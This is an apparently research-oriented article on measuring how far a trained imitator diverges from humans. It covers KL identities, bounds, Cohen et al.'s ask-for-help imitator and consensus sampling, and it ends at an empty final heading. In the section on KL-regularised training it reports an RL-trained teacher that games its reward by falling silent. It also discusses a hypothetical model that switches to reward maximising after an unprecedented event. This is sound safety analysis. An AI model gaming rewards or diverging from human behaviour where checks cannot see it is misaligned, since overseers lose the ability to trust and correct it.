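# Measuring how far a trained imitator diverges from the humans it was trained to imitate

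## Log loss, human entropy and divergence

An imitator is a machine learning model trained to predict what a human will do next. Its training data are records of what people did, such as a driver's steering, a player's moves or the words of a written reply. The demonstrator is the human, or the whole population of humans, who produced the records. The imitator receives a context, meaning everything the demonstrator has seen before choosing, and outputs a probability for each possible next action. To make the imitator act, one draws an action from those probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats.

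Some arguments for the safety of AI systems hold that a system that behaves closely enough like ordinary people is about as safe as they are. "Closely enough" means that some measure of divergence between the system and the humans is below a small number, epsilon. Applying such an argument to a real neural network requires checking this, which is difficult because the log loss, the score developers already have, includes both the imitator's error and the unpredictability of the humans themselves.

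The simplest way to build an imitator is behaviour cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, describe it as a reduction to supervised prediction, which means fitting a model to an expert's recorded behaviour so that it predicts the expert's actions from what the expert observed. In the most common version, the penalty for each prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded action. Language models are trained the same way, with a token (a word or a piece of one) as the action and the text so far as the observation. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, treat next-token prediction as a special case of behaviour cloning.

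The chatbots people use are no longer pure imitators. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how a model first learns to simulate many characters, and how post-training then elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. Anthropic says that post-training promotes knowledgeable and helpful responses and suppresses ineffective or harmful ones. Its *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data used in reinforcement learning. Such training optimizes for goals other than prediction, so there is no particular reason to expect the resulting model to stay within epsilon of any human. The safety argument therefore concerns pure predictors and systems that their designers deliberately keep close to imitation.

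*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes one such design. The system holds many candidate models of the demonstrator, weighted by how well each has predicted so far. At every step it takes the leading candidates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks the human to choose. In a toy simulation, a travel agent picks restaurants for fussy clients who leave if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. Over 20 runs the system asked the human about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client left. The guarantees assume that the true demonstrator is among the candidates, which Cohen and colleagues concede is unrealistic in many settings.

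### The identity

Fix a context. Let p(x) be the probability that the demonstrator does x, and q(x) the probability that the imitator gives to x. The log loss, also called cross-entropy, is the average penalty when the demonstrator does the acting:

L = −Σ p(x) log q(x)

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A perfect imitator has q = p, and its log loss is

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

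This is the human entropy, the unpredictability of the behaviour itself. To see what an imperfect imitator adds, write log q(x) as log p(x) − log(p(x)/q(x)) and substitute it into the first formula. The sum splits in two:

L = H(p) + Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from human to imitator, or forward KL, which equals −Σ p log(q/p). Since log t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, Σ p log(q/p) is at most Σ (q − p), which is at most zero, so forward KL is never negative. It equals zero only when q = p. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) reaches the same minimum by shifting q slightly away from p and showing that the cross-entropy rises.

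*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) states the identity for language models and relates it to file sizes. Arithmetic coding, a standard technique, turns an imitator into a compression program whose output is on average at most two bits longer than the log loss. No such program can produce output that is shorter on average than the entropy. The divergence is therefore the average number of extra bits used because the imitator's probabilities differ from the humans'.

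H(p) does not depend on q, so minimising the log loss also minimises the forward KL, and the developer can train q without knowing the entropy. An assessor who wants to calculate the divergence from the log loss, however, needs to know the entropy.

### Two people with the same log loss

Suppose a person can do one of three things with an email: reply, delete it or forward it. An imitator gives these probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. An erratic person chooses them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The log loss is

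−(0.5 log 0.4 + 0.3 log 0.4 + 0.2 log 0.2) = 0.458 + 0.275 + 0.322 = 1.055 nats

The person's own entropy is 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 = 1.030 nats, which leaves a divergence of 0.025. That is a decent imitation.

A more predictable person replies 80% of the time, forwards 20% and never deletes anything. The same imitator's log loss on this person is −(0.8 log 0.4 + 0.2 log 0.2), which is again 1.055 nats. But the person's entropy is only 0.500 nats, so the divergence is 0.555 nats, about 22 times as large as before.

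| | Reply | Delete | Forward | Log loss | Entropy | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | | | |
| Erratic person | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.055 | 1.030 | 0.025 |
| Predictable person | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.055 | 0.500 | 0.555 |

The two losses are equal because the imitator gives replying and deleting the same probability, so the loss doesn't depend on how a person's choices are split between the two.

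The predictable person also shows why the direction of the divergence matters. When the imitator deletes 40% of the emails of somebody who never deletes any, the forward KL is still a modest finite number, because it averages over what the human does. The reverse KL, KL(q‖p), is infinite, because it averages over what the imitator does, including deletions the human would never make. Cohen and colleagues bound the reverse KL for their design. Their bound grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the divergence per step shrinks towards zero. The reverse KL is more attractive for safety because it penalises actions that only the imitator would take. But computing it requires the human's probability for each thing the imitator does, which nobody has, and log loss gives information only about the forward KL.

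### Total variation and Hellinger distance

KL is awkward to translate into the chance of something going wrong because it is asymmetric and has no upper limit. Total variation distance translates directly. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, and it equals ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|. It is 0.1 for the erratic person and 0.4 for the predictable one, for whom the event with the largest difference is a deletion. If humans never do some harmful thing, the probability that the imitator does it is at most the total variation distance.

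The total variation distance also determines how well a test can tell the human from the imitator. If someone sees one action and must say which of the two produced it, the two error probabilities under the best possible rule add up to one minus the distance. *f-divergence, joint range, and statistical decision theory* (Han, 2021) gives this result as Le Cam's first lemma. At a distance of 0.1, the error probabilities add up to 0.9, hardly better than the 1 that guessing gives.

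Hellinger distance is the natural measure when there are many observations. Its square is

H²(p, q) = Σ (√p(x) − √q(x))²

which runs from 0 to 2. (Some authors halve it.) The squared distance is 0.013 for the erratic person and 0.469 for the predictable one. Its useful property is that 1 − H²/2 multiplies across independent observations, while total variation is always at least H²/2. From these two facts one can work out how much data is enough to tell imitator and human apart. For the two error probabilities to add up to no more than 0.005, 20 observed choices suffice with the predictable person; with the erratic one the same calculation asks for about 830. Rohatgi and colleagues use the distance in another way: on any quality score between 0 and 1, the imitator's average cannot fall below the demonstrator's by more than the Hellinger distance.

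An assessor who starts from log loss needs to get from KL to these distances. Pinsker's inequality is the usual route:

TV ≤ √(KL/2)

Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, points out its weakness. Total variation never exceeds 1, and above 2 nats the right-hand side does, so the inequality says nothing. He recommends the Bretagnolle–Huber bound:

TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL))

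The Bretagnolle–Huber bound always stays below 1. According to *On f-Divergences* (2018), Pinsker's bound is tighter up to about 1.594 nats, and Bretagnolle–Huber is tighter beyond that. The practical gain at large divergences is small, though. At 10 nats the Bretagnolle–Huber bound is 0.99998, which is too close to 1 to be of much use to anyone worried about harm. Canonne's proof also gives a bound on Hellinger distance that implies H² ≤ KL.

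A small KL always limits the other two distances, but they can be small even when the KL is large. For example, an imitator that gives zero probability to something humans do once in a million times has an infinite forward KL, even though it can be within 0.000001 of them in total variation. A large KL may therefore come from a difference that hardly matters.

### From tokens to whole replies

Unlike the email example, which had only one, a written reply has hundreds of choices, each depending on the ones before. Safety depends on the whole episode, which here is the complete reply.

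The probability of a reply is the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on. This holds for the human and for the imitator alike. The logarithm turns both products into sums, so the log ratio for the whole reply is a sum of log ratios for single tokens. Averaging over human replies then gives the chain rule:

KL(whole reply) = Σ over positions t of the average, over human-written beginnings, of KL(human's next token ‖ imitator's next token)

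*Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) works through the algebra of the KL chain rule line by line. The rule is exact and does not need the tokens to be independent. In *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026) contrast this with squared Hellinger distance, which has only what they call a pseudo chain rule. Its per-token values can add up to more than the value for the whole sequence, by a factor on the order of the sequence's length. This is a good reason to add up the per-token values in KL and convert the total at the end.

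The averages are taken over beginnings that humans wrote, even though a deployed imitator continues its own text. By the chain rule, the summed divergence still includes the imitator's first departure from text a human might have written, which must happen before it can reach text that no human would write. By Pinsker's inequality, the sum also limits how differently from humans the imitator behaves when it writes alone.

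Divergence adds up over the tokens of a reply. The decent imitation of the erratic person has a divergence of 0.025 nats, which comes to 25 nats if it recurs at each of 1,000 tokens. To keep the total for a reply of that length to 1 nat, the imitator must average 0.001 nats per token.

### The assessor's problem

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an imitator writes 1,000-token replies from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The assessor has 1,000,000 human replies held out from training, on which the imitator's mean log loss is 2,500 nats per reply, with a standard deviation of 300. Humans never write a certain kind of harmful reply, and the safety argument holds only if the imitator produces it with probability at most 10⁻⁶ per reply. A total variation distance below 10⁻⁶ between the imitator and humans would guarantee this, whatever the KL divergence.

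A log loss of 2,500 nats on a 1,000-token human reply is 2.5 nats per token. Spreading the probability evenly over the vocabulary would give a loss of 10.8 nats per token, so this imitator predicts people rather well. Its predictions could be used to compress the reply to about 450 bytes. The assessor needs to know how many fewer bytes a perfect imitator would use.

The log loss is routine to compute. The assessor runs each human reply through the imitator, adds up the negative logarithms of the token probabilities, and averages the totals over replies. This doesn't require knowing the humans' own probabilities, because the replies are already samples from them. The entropy is harder to estimate because its formula contains p(x), the probability that a human writes exactly the reply x. Counting how often a person gives each reply would work if there were only three options, but there are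 about 10^4,699 possible replies of 1,000 tokens, and a million samples give no useful count for any of them.

To show that an imitator's divergence is small, the assessor needs a lower bound on the human entropy, but a second model's log loss gives only an upper bound. *Using Prosody to Predict Syntactic Structure* (2026), a study of how speech melody relates to grammar, soundly uses a trained model's cross-entropy as an upper bound on the entropy of a similarly unknown distribution. In the assessor's case, if a rival model has an expected loss of 2,480 nats on such replies, the human entropy is at most 2,480 nats, so the first imitator's divergence is at least 20 nats and could be larger.

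Even when nobody can improve on a model, its log loss may still exceed the entropy of human writing. Mazor and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert, on which much of cryptography depends), there are sources of text on which every efficient next-token predictor has an excess log loss that grows at least in proportion to the length of the text. Human writing may be nothing like these sources, but we couldn't tell from a plateau in log loss.

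The assessor can compute the log loss, 2,500 nats, but not the human entropy, and the divergence is the difference between them. If the entropy is 2,499.9 nats, the divergence is 0.1 nats, but if the entropy is 2,400 nats, the divergence is 100. Any error in the entropy estimate causes an equally large error in the divergence, so an estimate that is off by 1% would change the divergence by about 25 nats.

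## How small the divergence has to be

To judge a measured divergence, an assessor needs a threshold, which has to be derived from the definition of KL divergence. For the illustrative imitator with 1,000-token replies, the threshold is a millionth of a nat per reply. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with their design, events that would be extremely unlikely with the human in charge stay unlikely when the imitator takes over, but their theorems don't provide a usable threshold for trained networks. The constants are enormous, and the proofs assume that one of the system's candidate models describes the human exactly, which isn't guaranteed for any trained network.

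### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

The candidate models start with prior weights that add up to one, and the system updates them by Bayes' rule whenever the human acts. It ranks the models by current weight and keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. Lowering α keeps more models and makes the system more cautious.

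Each action gets its lowest probability among these top models, and the system asks the human with the remaining probability, θ. Suppose the system is choosing what to do with an email and has two top models. One gives replying, deleting and forwarding probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, while the other gives 0.8, 0 and 0.2. The minimums are 0.5, 0 and 0.2, so θ is 0.3. The system will not delete the email on its own, because one of the top models gives deletion a probability of 0.

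Let w be the prior weight of the true model of the human and |A| the number of available actions, and define

s = |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12)

Cohen and colleagues then prove the following, among other things:

- Theorem 1: the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most s. Requests for help therefore become rarer, though they may never stop.
- Theorem 2: with probability at least 1 − α/w, the true model stays among the top models at every step.
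- Theorem 4: if it does stay there, the reverse KL over the first t steps, KL(imitator‖human), is at most s^(1/3) t^(2/3) / (1 − α/w)² − log(1 − α/w).
- Theorem 5: let b be the probability that some bad event happens within t steps when the human does all the acting. The probability that it happens under the imitator, while the true model stays among the top models, is at most

t²s / [log(t²s / 27b) − 3 log log(1 + (t²s)^(1/3) / (3b^(1/3)))]³

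Theorems 4 and 5 also require that the environment and the human react to an action the same way whether the human or the imitator chose it.

Both rest on a simple inequality. If the true model is among the top models, the minimum for an action cannot exceed the human's own probability for it. Asking the human adds θ times the human's probability. So

imitator's probability of an action ≤ (1 + θ) × human's probability of it

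and over a whole run the factors (1 + θ) multiply. The unwieldy formula in Theorem 5 comes from the difficulty of limiting how much the system asks in exactly those rare runs where something bad happens.

### Putting numbers into the theorems

For an easy problem with two actions, a prior weight w of 0.01, α = 10⁻⁴ and 1,000 steps, s is about 4.8 × 10¹⁵.

Theorem 2 is useful here because it guarantees that the true model survives with probability at least 0.99. The other bounds are too loose to be useful. Theorem 1 would allow the system to ask at every step for the first 4.8 × 10¹⁵ steps, or about 150 million years at one action a second. Theorem 4 allows a divergence of about 17 million nats, but if the human always gives both actions at least a 1% chance, the divergence from any imitator over 1,000 steps can't exceed 4,605 nats anyway.

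Theorem 5 gives a bound below 1 only if the event's probability under the human is below about e^(−16.9 million), or 10^(−7.3 million). For the bound to be one in a million, the human probability would have to be around 10^(−734 million). For comparison, any particular sequence of 1,000 fair coin flips has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹. For practical purposes, the theorem is therefore informative only about things the human would never do, and it is strong for those because the bound falls to zero.

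It still leaves out the 1% of cases in which the true model may drop out of the top set. An assessor who wants the total probability of harm below 10⁻⁶ has to count those cases too. That means setting α to 10⁻⁸ instead of 10⁻⁴, which makes s a trillion times larger.

The design probably works much better than these bounds suggest. In the travel-agent simulation there were 17 possible actions and 531,441 candidate models, and α was 10⁻¹⁴. If all the models start with equal weight, Theorem 1 allows about 2 × 10⁵⁰ requests to the human, but the system made only about 487. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α unfortunate and don't know whether a better proof would improve it. They also suggest letting the human act alone for a while first, so that the true model starts with a larger weight.

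The simple inequality offers another way to get a usable guarantee. Because θ is available before each step, an operator could keep a running total and hand control to the human for good just before the total passes 3. Every possible course of events would then be at most e³, or about 20, times as probable as under the human, provided the true model stays in the top set. In the travel-agent simulation, however, the human would have taken over very early, because the total must have come to nearly 500.

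### Why the theorems give no tolerance for a trained network

Cohen and colleagues assume that one of the candidate models matches the human exactly, which they call realizability. They leave approximate versions, in which some candidate is only close to the human, outside the scope of the paper. They think it plausible that if the best available approximation rarely causes some bad event, the imitator will rarely cause it too, but they don't prove this. So they give no bound on the harm from a network that is within epsilon of the human, and an assessor would need such a bound to decide how small epsilon has to be.

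Cohen announced the result in a forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021). In the comments, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked how much training data it would take to reduce the KL divergence to epsilon. Cohen answered that his bound would not approach zero with any amount of data.

Christiano also worried about w. He imagined N candidate models, only one of them right, where the wrong ones disagree at different moments and the system has to ask about all N decisions. The number of questions then grows like 1/w, and for a model of a real person he thought w might be below 2^(−10¹⁴). Cohen accepted that nothing better is possible in this worst case but considered it far-fetched. With real data, he expected each early observation to eliminate a good share of the wrong models and the weight on the truth to grow quickly. In the fuller text of *Formal Solution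 to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano added that keeping the risk of catastrophe within a factor of 1 + ε of the human's seems to take at least 1/ε questions, and Cohen doubted that one could do better.

A neural network doesn't keep a weighted list of models, but one could train several networks and ask the human whenever they disagree. Evan Hubinger objected in the same discussion that networks from the same training process tend to behave alike, so they could all make the same mistake without triggering a question to the human.

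### Deriving the tolerance

The assessor can do without candidate models and start from the divergence itself. Let δ be the probability that the imitator writes the harmful kind of reply, which humans never write. Now imagine a corrected imitator q′ that never writes it either and divides the freed probability among all other replies in proportion, so that q′(x) = q(x)/(1 − δ). Every human reply is one of those other replies. Substituting into the definition of forward KL gives

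KL(p‖q) = KL(p‖q′) − log(1 − δ)

The first term on the right is never negative. If the forward KL is at most ε, it follows that −log(1 − δ) ≤ ε, or

δ ≤ 1 − e^(−ε)

For small ε, the right-hand side is almost exactly ε. To keep the probability of the harmful reply at or below 10⁻⁶, the assessor must therefore show that the forward KL is at most 10⁻⁶ nats per reply. By the chain rule, this is an average of 10⁻⁹ nats per token.

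No better inequality can loosen this limit. An imitator that copies humans perfectly, except that it writes the harmful reply once in a million times, has a forward KL of almost exactly 10⁻⁶, so any looser limit would accept an imitator that breaks the requirement. The limit is already much looser than those from general-purpose bounds. Pinsker's inequality would require 2 × 10⁻¹² nats, because it covers every event, including events that humans cause half the time.

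Humans may write such replies, but extremely rarely. If they do so with probability 10⁻⁹, an imitator with a forward KL of 10⁻⁶ can write them with probability up to about 1.008 × 10⁻⁶, which is barely more than if humans never wrote them.

At this tolerance, a perfect imitator would compress all 1,000,000 held-out replies into less than 1.5 fewer bits in total than the trained imitator would. The tolerance is one part in 2.5 billion of the log loss, so a 1% error in the entropy estimate is 25 million times the tolerance.

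The requirement is stricter still for a whole deployment. If each reply has a 10⁻⁶ chance of being harmful, a system that writes a million independent replies has a 63% chance of writing at least one harmful one. Keeping the risk for all million replies together to 10⁻⁶ requires a divergence of no more than 10⁻¹² nats per reply. Some supporters of imitation favor it partly because it could be used for long runs. *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment*, a forum post, proposes running a faithful simulation of a human faster and faster as technology improves, to obtain what amounts to a superhuman alignment researcher. Each step of such a simulation would have to be more faithful as the number of steps grew.

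### What reverse KL would allow

Theorem 4 bounds the reverse KL, which treats the harmful reply very differently from the forward KL. If humans never write that reply and the reverse KL is finite, the imitator never writes it either. This holds even at a divergence of 17 million nats, which is why Theorem 5 can be so strong for impossible events even though its constants are so bad.

The advantage mostly disappears if the human probability is merely tiny. Suppose humans write the harmful reply with probability b = 10⁻⁹ and the reverse KL is at most 0.01 nats. Merging all replies into two classes, harmful and harmless, cannot increase the divergence, so the imitator's probability δ must satisfy

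δ log(δ/b) + (1 − δ) log((1 − δ)/(1 − b)) ≤ 0.01

The largest such δ is about 8 × 10⁻⁴, which is 800,000 times the human rate and 800 times what the assessor can accept. It can be this large because the divergence uses the logarithm of the probability ratio. Making an event a thousand times more probable raises that logarithm by only 6.9 nats, and the divergence weights the increase by how often the event happens.

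To keep δ at 10⁻⁶ when b is 10⁻⁹, the reverse KL must be at most 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ nats, about six times the tolerance for forward KL. For 0.01 nats to be enough, the human probability would have to be below about 10⁻⁴³⁴⁹. How strict the limit on reverse KL must be therefore depends on whether the human probability is exactly zero or only very small, such as 10⁻⁹, and no one can settle that by collecting human replies.

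The assessor can't choose the more convenient direction, because log loss gives information about forward KL, and a small forward KL doesn't imply a small reverse KL. The almost perfect imitator that writes the harmful reply once in a million times has a forward KL of 10⁻⁶ and an infinite reverse KL. A held-out test set therefore gives information about a different quantity from the one in Theorem 4, so a good test result doesn't show that a network has the property in the theorem.

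### Systems trained to stay close to an imitator

The direction matters even more when developers use the imitator as a reference point. A common way to train a chatbot is to start from a pure predictor, reward the system for good answers and penalise it for moving away from the predictor. The penalty is the KL divergence from the new system to the predictor. One would like to conclude that the new system is close to humans if it is close to the predictor and the predictor is close to humans.

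Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a new system π can diverge infinitely from a trusted human τ even when both are close to the imitator β. For any ε > 0, KL(π‖β) and KL(τ‖β) can both be at most ε while KL(π‖τ) is infinite (Proposition 1).

The proof needs only one yes-or-no action. The human never takes it, while the imitator and the new system both take it with probability ε/2 (or ½, if ε is more than 1). The new system is identical to the imitator, so KL(π‖β) is zero. The human's divergence from the imitator, KL(τ‖β), is −log(1 − ε/2), which is less than ε. But the new system sometimes does what the human never does, so KL(π‖τ) is infinite. KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, which says that the direct distance between two points is never more than the distance through a third. According to the paper, training an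 imitator can typically guarantee only a small KL(τ‖β).

Optimisation can make the gap much worse, so a certificate for the imitator does not cover a system trained from it. Suppose the assessor has somehow certified that the imitator writes the harmful reply with probability 10⁻⁶. A system that always writes it, and is otherwise like the imitator, is only log(10⁶) = 13.8 nats away. Allowing a divergence of just 0.01 nats is enough to raise the probability from one in a million to about 1.6 in a thousand.

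Cohen, Bengio and colleagues trained a language model, Mixtral, to play a teacher and rewarded it for positive sentiment in a simulated student's responses. They gave it a budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation for diverging from the imitator of humans. The trained teacher used most of its budget early on to switch to near-silence, because an empty response from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. A budget of 10 nats allows the system to make a kind of conversation about 22,000 times more common. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 training conversations had a teacher who kept saying nothing to a student who needed an answer. If they are right, the trained system diverged from the humans by more than 10 nats while staying within 10 nats of their imitator.

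The main theoretical result concerns unprecedented events. An ideal Bayesian imitator must give real weight to a model that behaves like the human until some simple event happens for the first time, then starts to maximise reward. Data from before the event can't be evidence against such a model. The KL divergence from switching to its behaviour depends on the length of the program needed to describe the event and the goal, and more training data does not raise it directly. Some simple events will occur in the added data and no longer be unprecedented, but the complexity of the simplest remaining one grows extremely slowly. The theorem is about an idealised predictor that no computer can run, and the experiment confirms only parts of the argument. Still, a held-out test set can't detect the change in behaviour either, because it contains no contexts from after an event that hasn't happened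 yet.

Total variation distance obeys the triangle inequality, but limiting it does not solve the problem. Under such a limit, a reward-maximising system raises the probability of only the actions with the highest reward. If the reward is flawed, the system may shift as much probability as the limit allows onto the behaviour that developers wanted to prevent, even if the reference is a perfect copy of the human.

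The imitator that asks for help solves the problem in theory. The probability it gives to any action other than asking never exceeds the human's, as long as the true model is among the top ones. Any system within a given KL divergence of those probabilities is then within the same divergence of the human. How to approximate such an imitator with a real network is an open question, according to Cohen, Bengio and colleagues.

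### The case for a looser tolerance

The divergence may not need to be as small as one millionth of a nat. Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced imitator of humans would very likely not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few humans would accept extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation, easy to tell apart from any human, and an advanced imitator will probably be a good one. On this view, it is enough to rule out gross failures of imitation, and a much larger divergence would be tolerable.

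This is convincing about what an imitator usually does. It is less so about what it does once in a million times, because an imitator with one rare and terrible habit is an excellent imitation on any average measure. The formula for δ gives the price of each tolerance for the illustrative imitator:

| Forward KL per reply | Average per token | Highest possible probability of a reply humans never write | Share of the 2,500-nat log loss |
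|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ nats | 10⁻⁹ | 0.0001% | 1 part in 2.5 billion |
| 0.01 nats | 10⁻⁵ | 1% | 1 part in 250,000 |
| 0.1 nats | 10⁻⁴ | 9.5% | 1 part in 25,000 |
| 1 nat | 0.001 | 63% | 1 part in 2,500 |
| 25 nats | 0.025 | over 99.999% | 1 part in 100 |

Someone who only wants to rule out an imitator that is more likely than not to do the terrible thing can accept a divergence of about 0.7 nats. The measurement is easier with this looser tolerance but still hard, because the assessor has to know the human entropy to within about 0.03%.

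Forward KL alone doesn't justify a looser tolerance, even if a catastrophe takes many un-human replies in a row. If it took three, each with a probability of 1%, and we could multiply those probabilities, the product would be 10⁻⁶ and 0.01 nats per reply would be enough. But forward KL averages over contexts that humans produced. After its first un-human reply, the imitator is in a context that had no weight in that average, so the second and third un-human replies could be certain. Ruling this out would require evidence about how the imitator behaves after its own mistakes.

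*Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, a 2019 post by the researcher David Krueger, raises a similar worry. Human decisions involve planning, so a capable imitator should learn an approximation of the human planning process. It might miss, for instance, that people plan only so far ahead or want only so much of a thing. Such an imitator could closely match people in ordinary situations but pursue a goal without limit in others. Krueger was unsure how much this matters and allowed that the approximation might be good enough.

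Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to account for all of its data, and that nobody in the data plans by first taking over the world. A model that switched to unlimited planning in a few special contexts would be an oddly complicated explanation of ordinary human behaviour. In their view, a learning algorithm good enough to be dangerous would find the simpler explanation. This seems right for situations the data cover. The disagreement is about situations they do not cover, and a small divergence on held-out data does not show how the model would behave in those.

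### Guarantees that ask for less than imitation

KL divergence counts every difference, even in punctuation and taste, but the harm requirement concerns only harmful replies. An assessor with a reliable way to recognise those replies could look for them directly, without estimating human entropy. Several recent proposals narrow the measured property in other ways, and each has a different requirement.

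*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) bounds the probability of a specified harm. Before an action, the method considers many theories of the world and multiplies each theory's current plausibility by the probability of harm it predicts. It picks the theory with the largest product and uses that theory's prediction as an upper limit on the risk. With independent data from a fixed source, the limit is valid from some point on, but the theorem doesn't specify when. The system doesn't have to resemble a human. However, the method still needs the realizability assumption, because the true theory must be among the theories considered and have a prior weight above zero. Someone also has to supply data about what counts as harm.

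*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) compares rewards instead of distributions. Its agent asks a human mentor for help in unfamiliar situations. The agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, even when some mistakes are irreversible, and the rate of asking falls towards zero. The paper replaces the list of candidate models with a measure of similarity between situations, and assumes that what the mentor would do in one situation is a reasonable guide to similar ones.

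When describing a situation takes n dimensions, the bound on the total shortfall in reward grows with the number of steps T like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), so the bound weakens as n increases. In ten dimensions, the bound on the average shortfall per step shrinks like T^(−1/22), and reducing it tenfold takes 10²² times as many steps. Ten numbers are unlikely to be enough to describe the context of a written reply. A follow-up paper, *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025), removes the mentor and lets the agent abstain when a situation looks unfamiliar.

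A third comparison is with other models. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) assumes that at least s out of k models are safe, without assuming anyone knows which. Its algorithm picks a model at random, draws a reply from it and looks up the probability that every model gives to that reply. It accepts the reply with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest values divided by the average of all k. After R rejections it gives no answer. The paper proves that the probability of a harmful output is at most R times the average probability for the s safest models, whatever counts as harmful.

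This method uses no KL tolerance and requires no entropy estimate. With R = 10, it meets the illustrative requirement of 10⁻⁶ if the safest s models have an average risk of 10⁻⁷. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) extends the method by tracking failed rounds and excluding models that appear unsafe for the task.

The models must overlap, meaning that they give substantial probability to the same replies, and even similar models may not overlap on long replies. Suppose that at least one of two models is safe, and that they differ at every token as much as the imitator in the email example differed from the erratic person. If the tokens are independent, the models' overlap on a 1,000-token reply is at most about 0.0017, so ten rounds would end without an answer at least 98% of the time. With 600 rounds, that figure could fall to about 37%, but the permitted risk would be 600 times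 that of the safer model.

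## Measuring held-out log loss and its error

Log loss is easier to measure than human entropy, but a careless measurement can still be wrong by tens of nats per reply. Most of the usual mistakes make the imitator look better than it is, either by lowering its measured log loss or by overstating the precision of the result.

### Choosing the test replies

The test replies should come from people who contributed nothing to the training data. Otherwise the imitator can learn a person's habits in training and predict that person's test replies better than it would a stranger's. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained Centaur, a language model that imitates participants in psychology experiments, on 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. If the demonstrator is a single person, the assessor can only split the replies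 by date.

Shuffling the records and splitting them at random can put records from the same source in both parts. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, first split a set of maths problems within each difficulty level, although the problems at different levels came from the same 100 original questions. At least 28 of the roughly 35 original questions in one part also ended up in the other. The leak barely changed Qiu's results, but a similar one could greatly affect a test of a model that memorises text.

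The replies should also be newer than the training data. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) measured the log loss of 80 language models on text published in July 2026. The paper notes that a recent date doesn't guarantee a clean test, since new publications can overlap with old ones. Some new text is also written by language models, so it isn't a record of human behaviour.

### Removing text the imitator has seen

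Contamination, meaning test text in the training data, can make a log loss meaningless. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of a test set of 5,000 competition maths problems. Extrapolating from the models trained without the test set, they estimated that the lowest loss reachable with unlimited computing power was 3.594. Almost all the models trained with a single copy had a loss below that limit. With 316 copies, the extrapolated limit fell to 0.0347. The models had memorised the problems. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, success rates fell back to those of the models trained without the test set.

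An imitator's expected log loss can be lower than the human entropy only if the test set contains text the imitator was trained on. Since nobody knows the entropy, a loss lowered by this contamination looks like the loss of a very good imitator.

Smaller leaks are harder to notice. In *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed*, Tseng, Parcollet and colleagues (2025) studied LibriSpeech, a standard speech recognition test made from audiobooks. They found that the Pile, a public training corpus, contains the books behind 6,873 of the 11,126 test utterances. Models trained on the Pile gave the leaked sentences slightly higher probabilities than the rest. But simple word-sequence models that had seen neither group did the same, so the leaked sentences were probably just easier to predict.

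*Nacrith* (2026), which describes a compression program built on a language model, has the same problem. The program needed 0.723 bits per byte for a government report published a year after the model's release, and 0.918 for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. *Nacrith* concludes that memorisation isn't the main reason for the program's good results. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because government prose may be so much more predictable than Victorian fiction that the difference hides an effect of memorisation.

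To isolate the effect, Tseng and colleagues trained models with and without 82 books that contained test sentences. In one comparison, the leaked sentences had a perplexity (the exponential of the log loss per word) of 126.34 when the books were left out of training and 123.84 when they were included. The difference is only 0.02 nats per word, but it adds up to 15 nats over a 750-word reply, which is 15 million times the assessor's tolerance.

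An assessor with access to the training data can search it for the test replies. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) uses a common method, flagging every test item that shares 13 consecutive words with the training corpus and scoring the model again without those items. In nine of its twelve tasks, fewer than 0.3% of the items matched. The method misses paraphrases, and it also changes which humans the test is about. Replies that share 13 consecutive words with existing text are often formulaic, such as legal notices, and easy to predict. If the assessor discards 0.3% of the replies, the result describes only the other 99.7%, and the discarded share is 3,000 times the 10⁻⁶ in the safety requirement. It is best to report the log loss both with and without the flagged replies.

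### Tokens, bytes and whole replies

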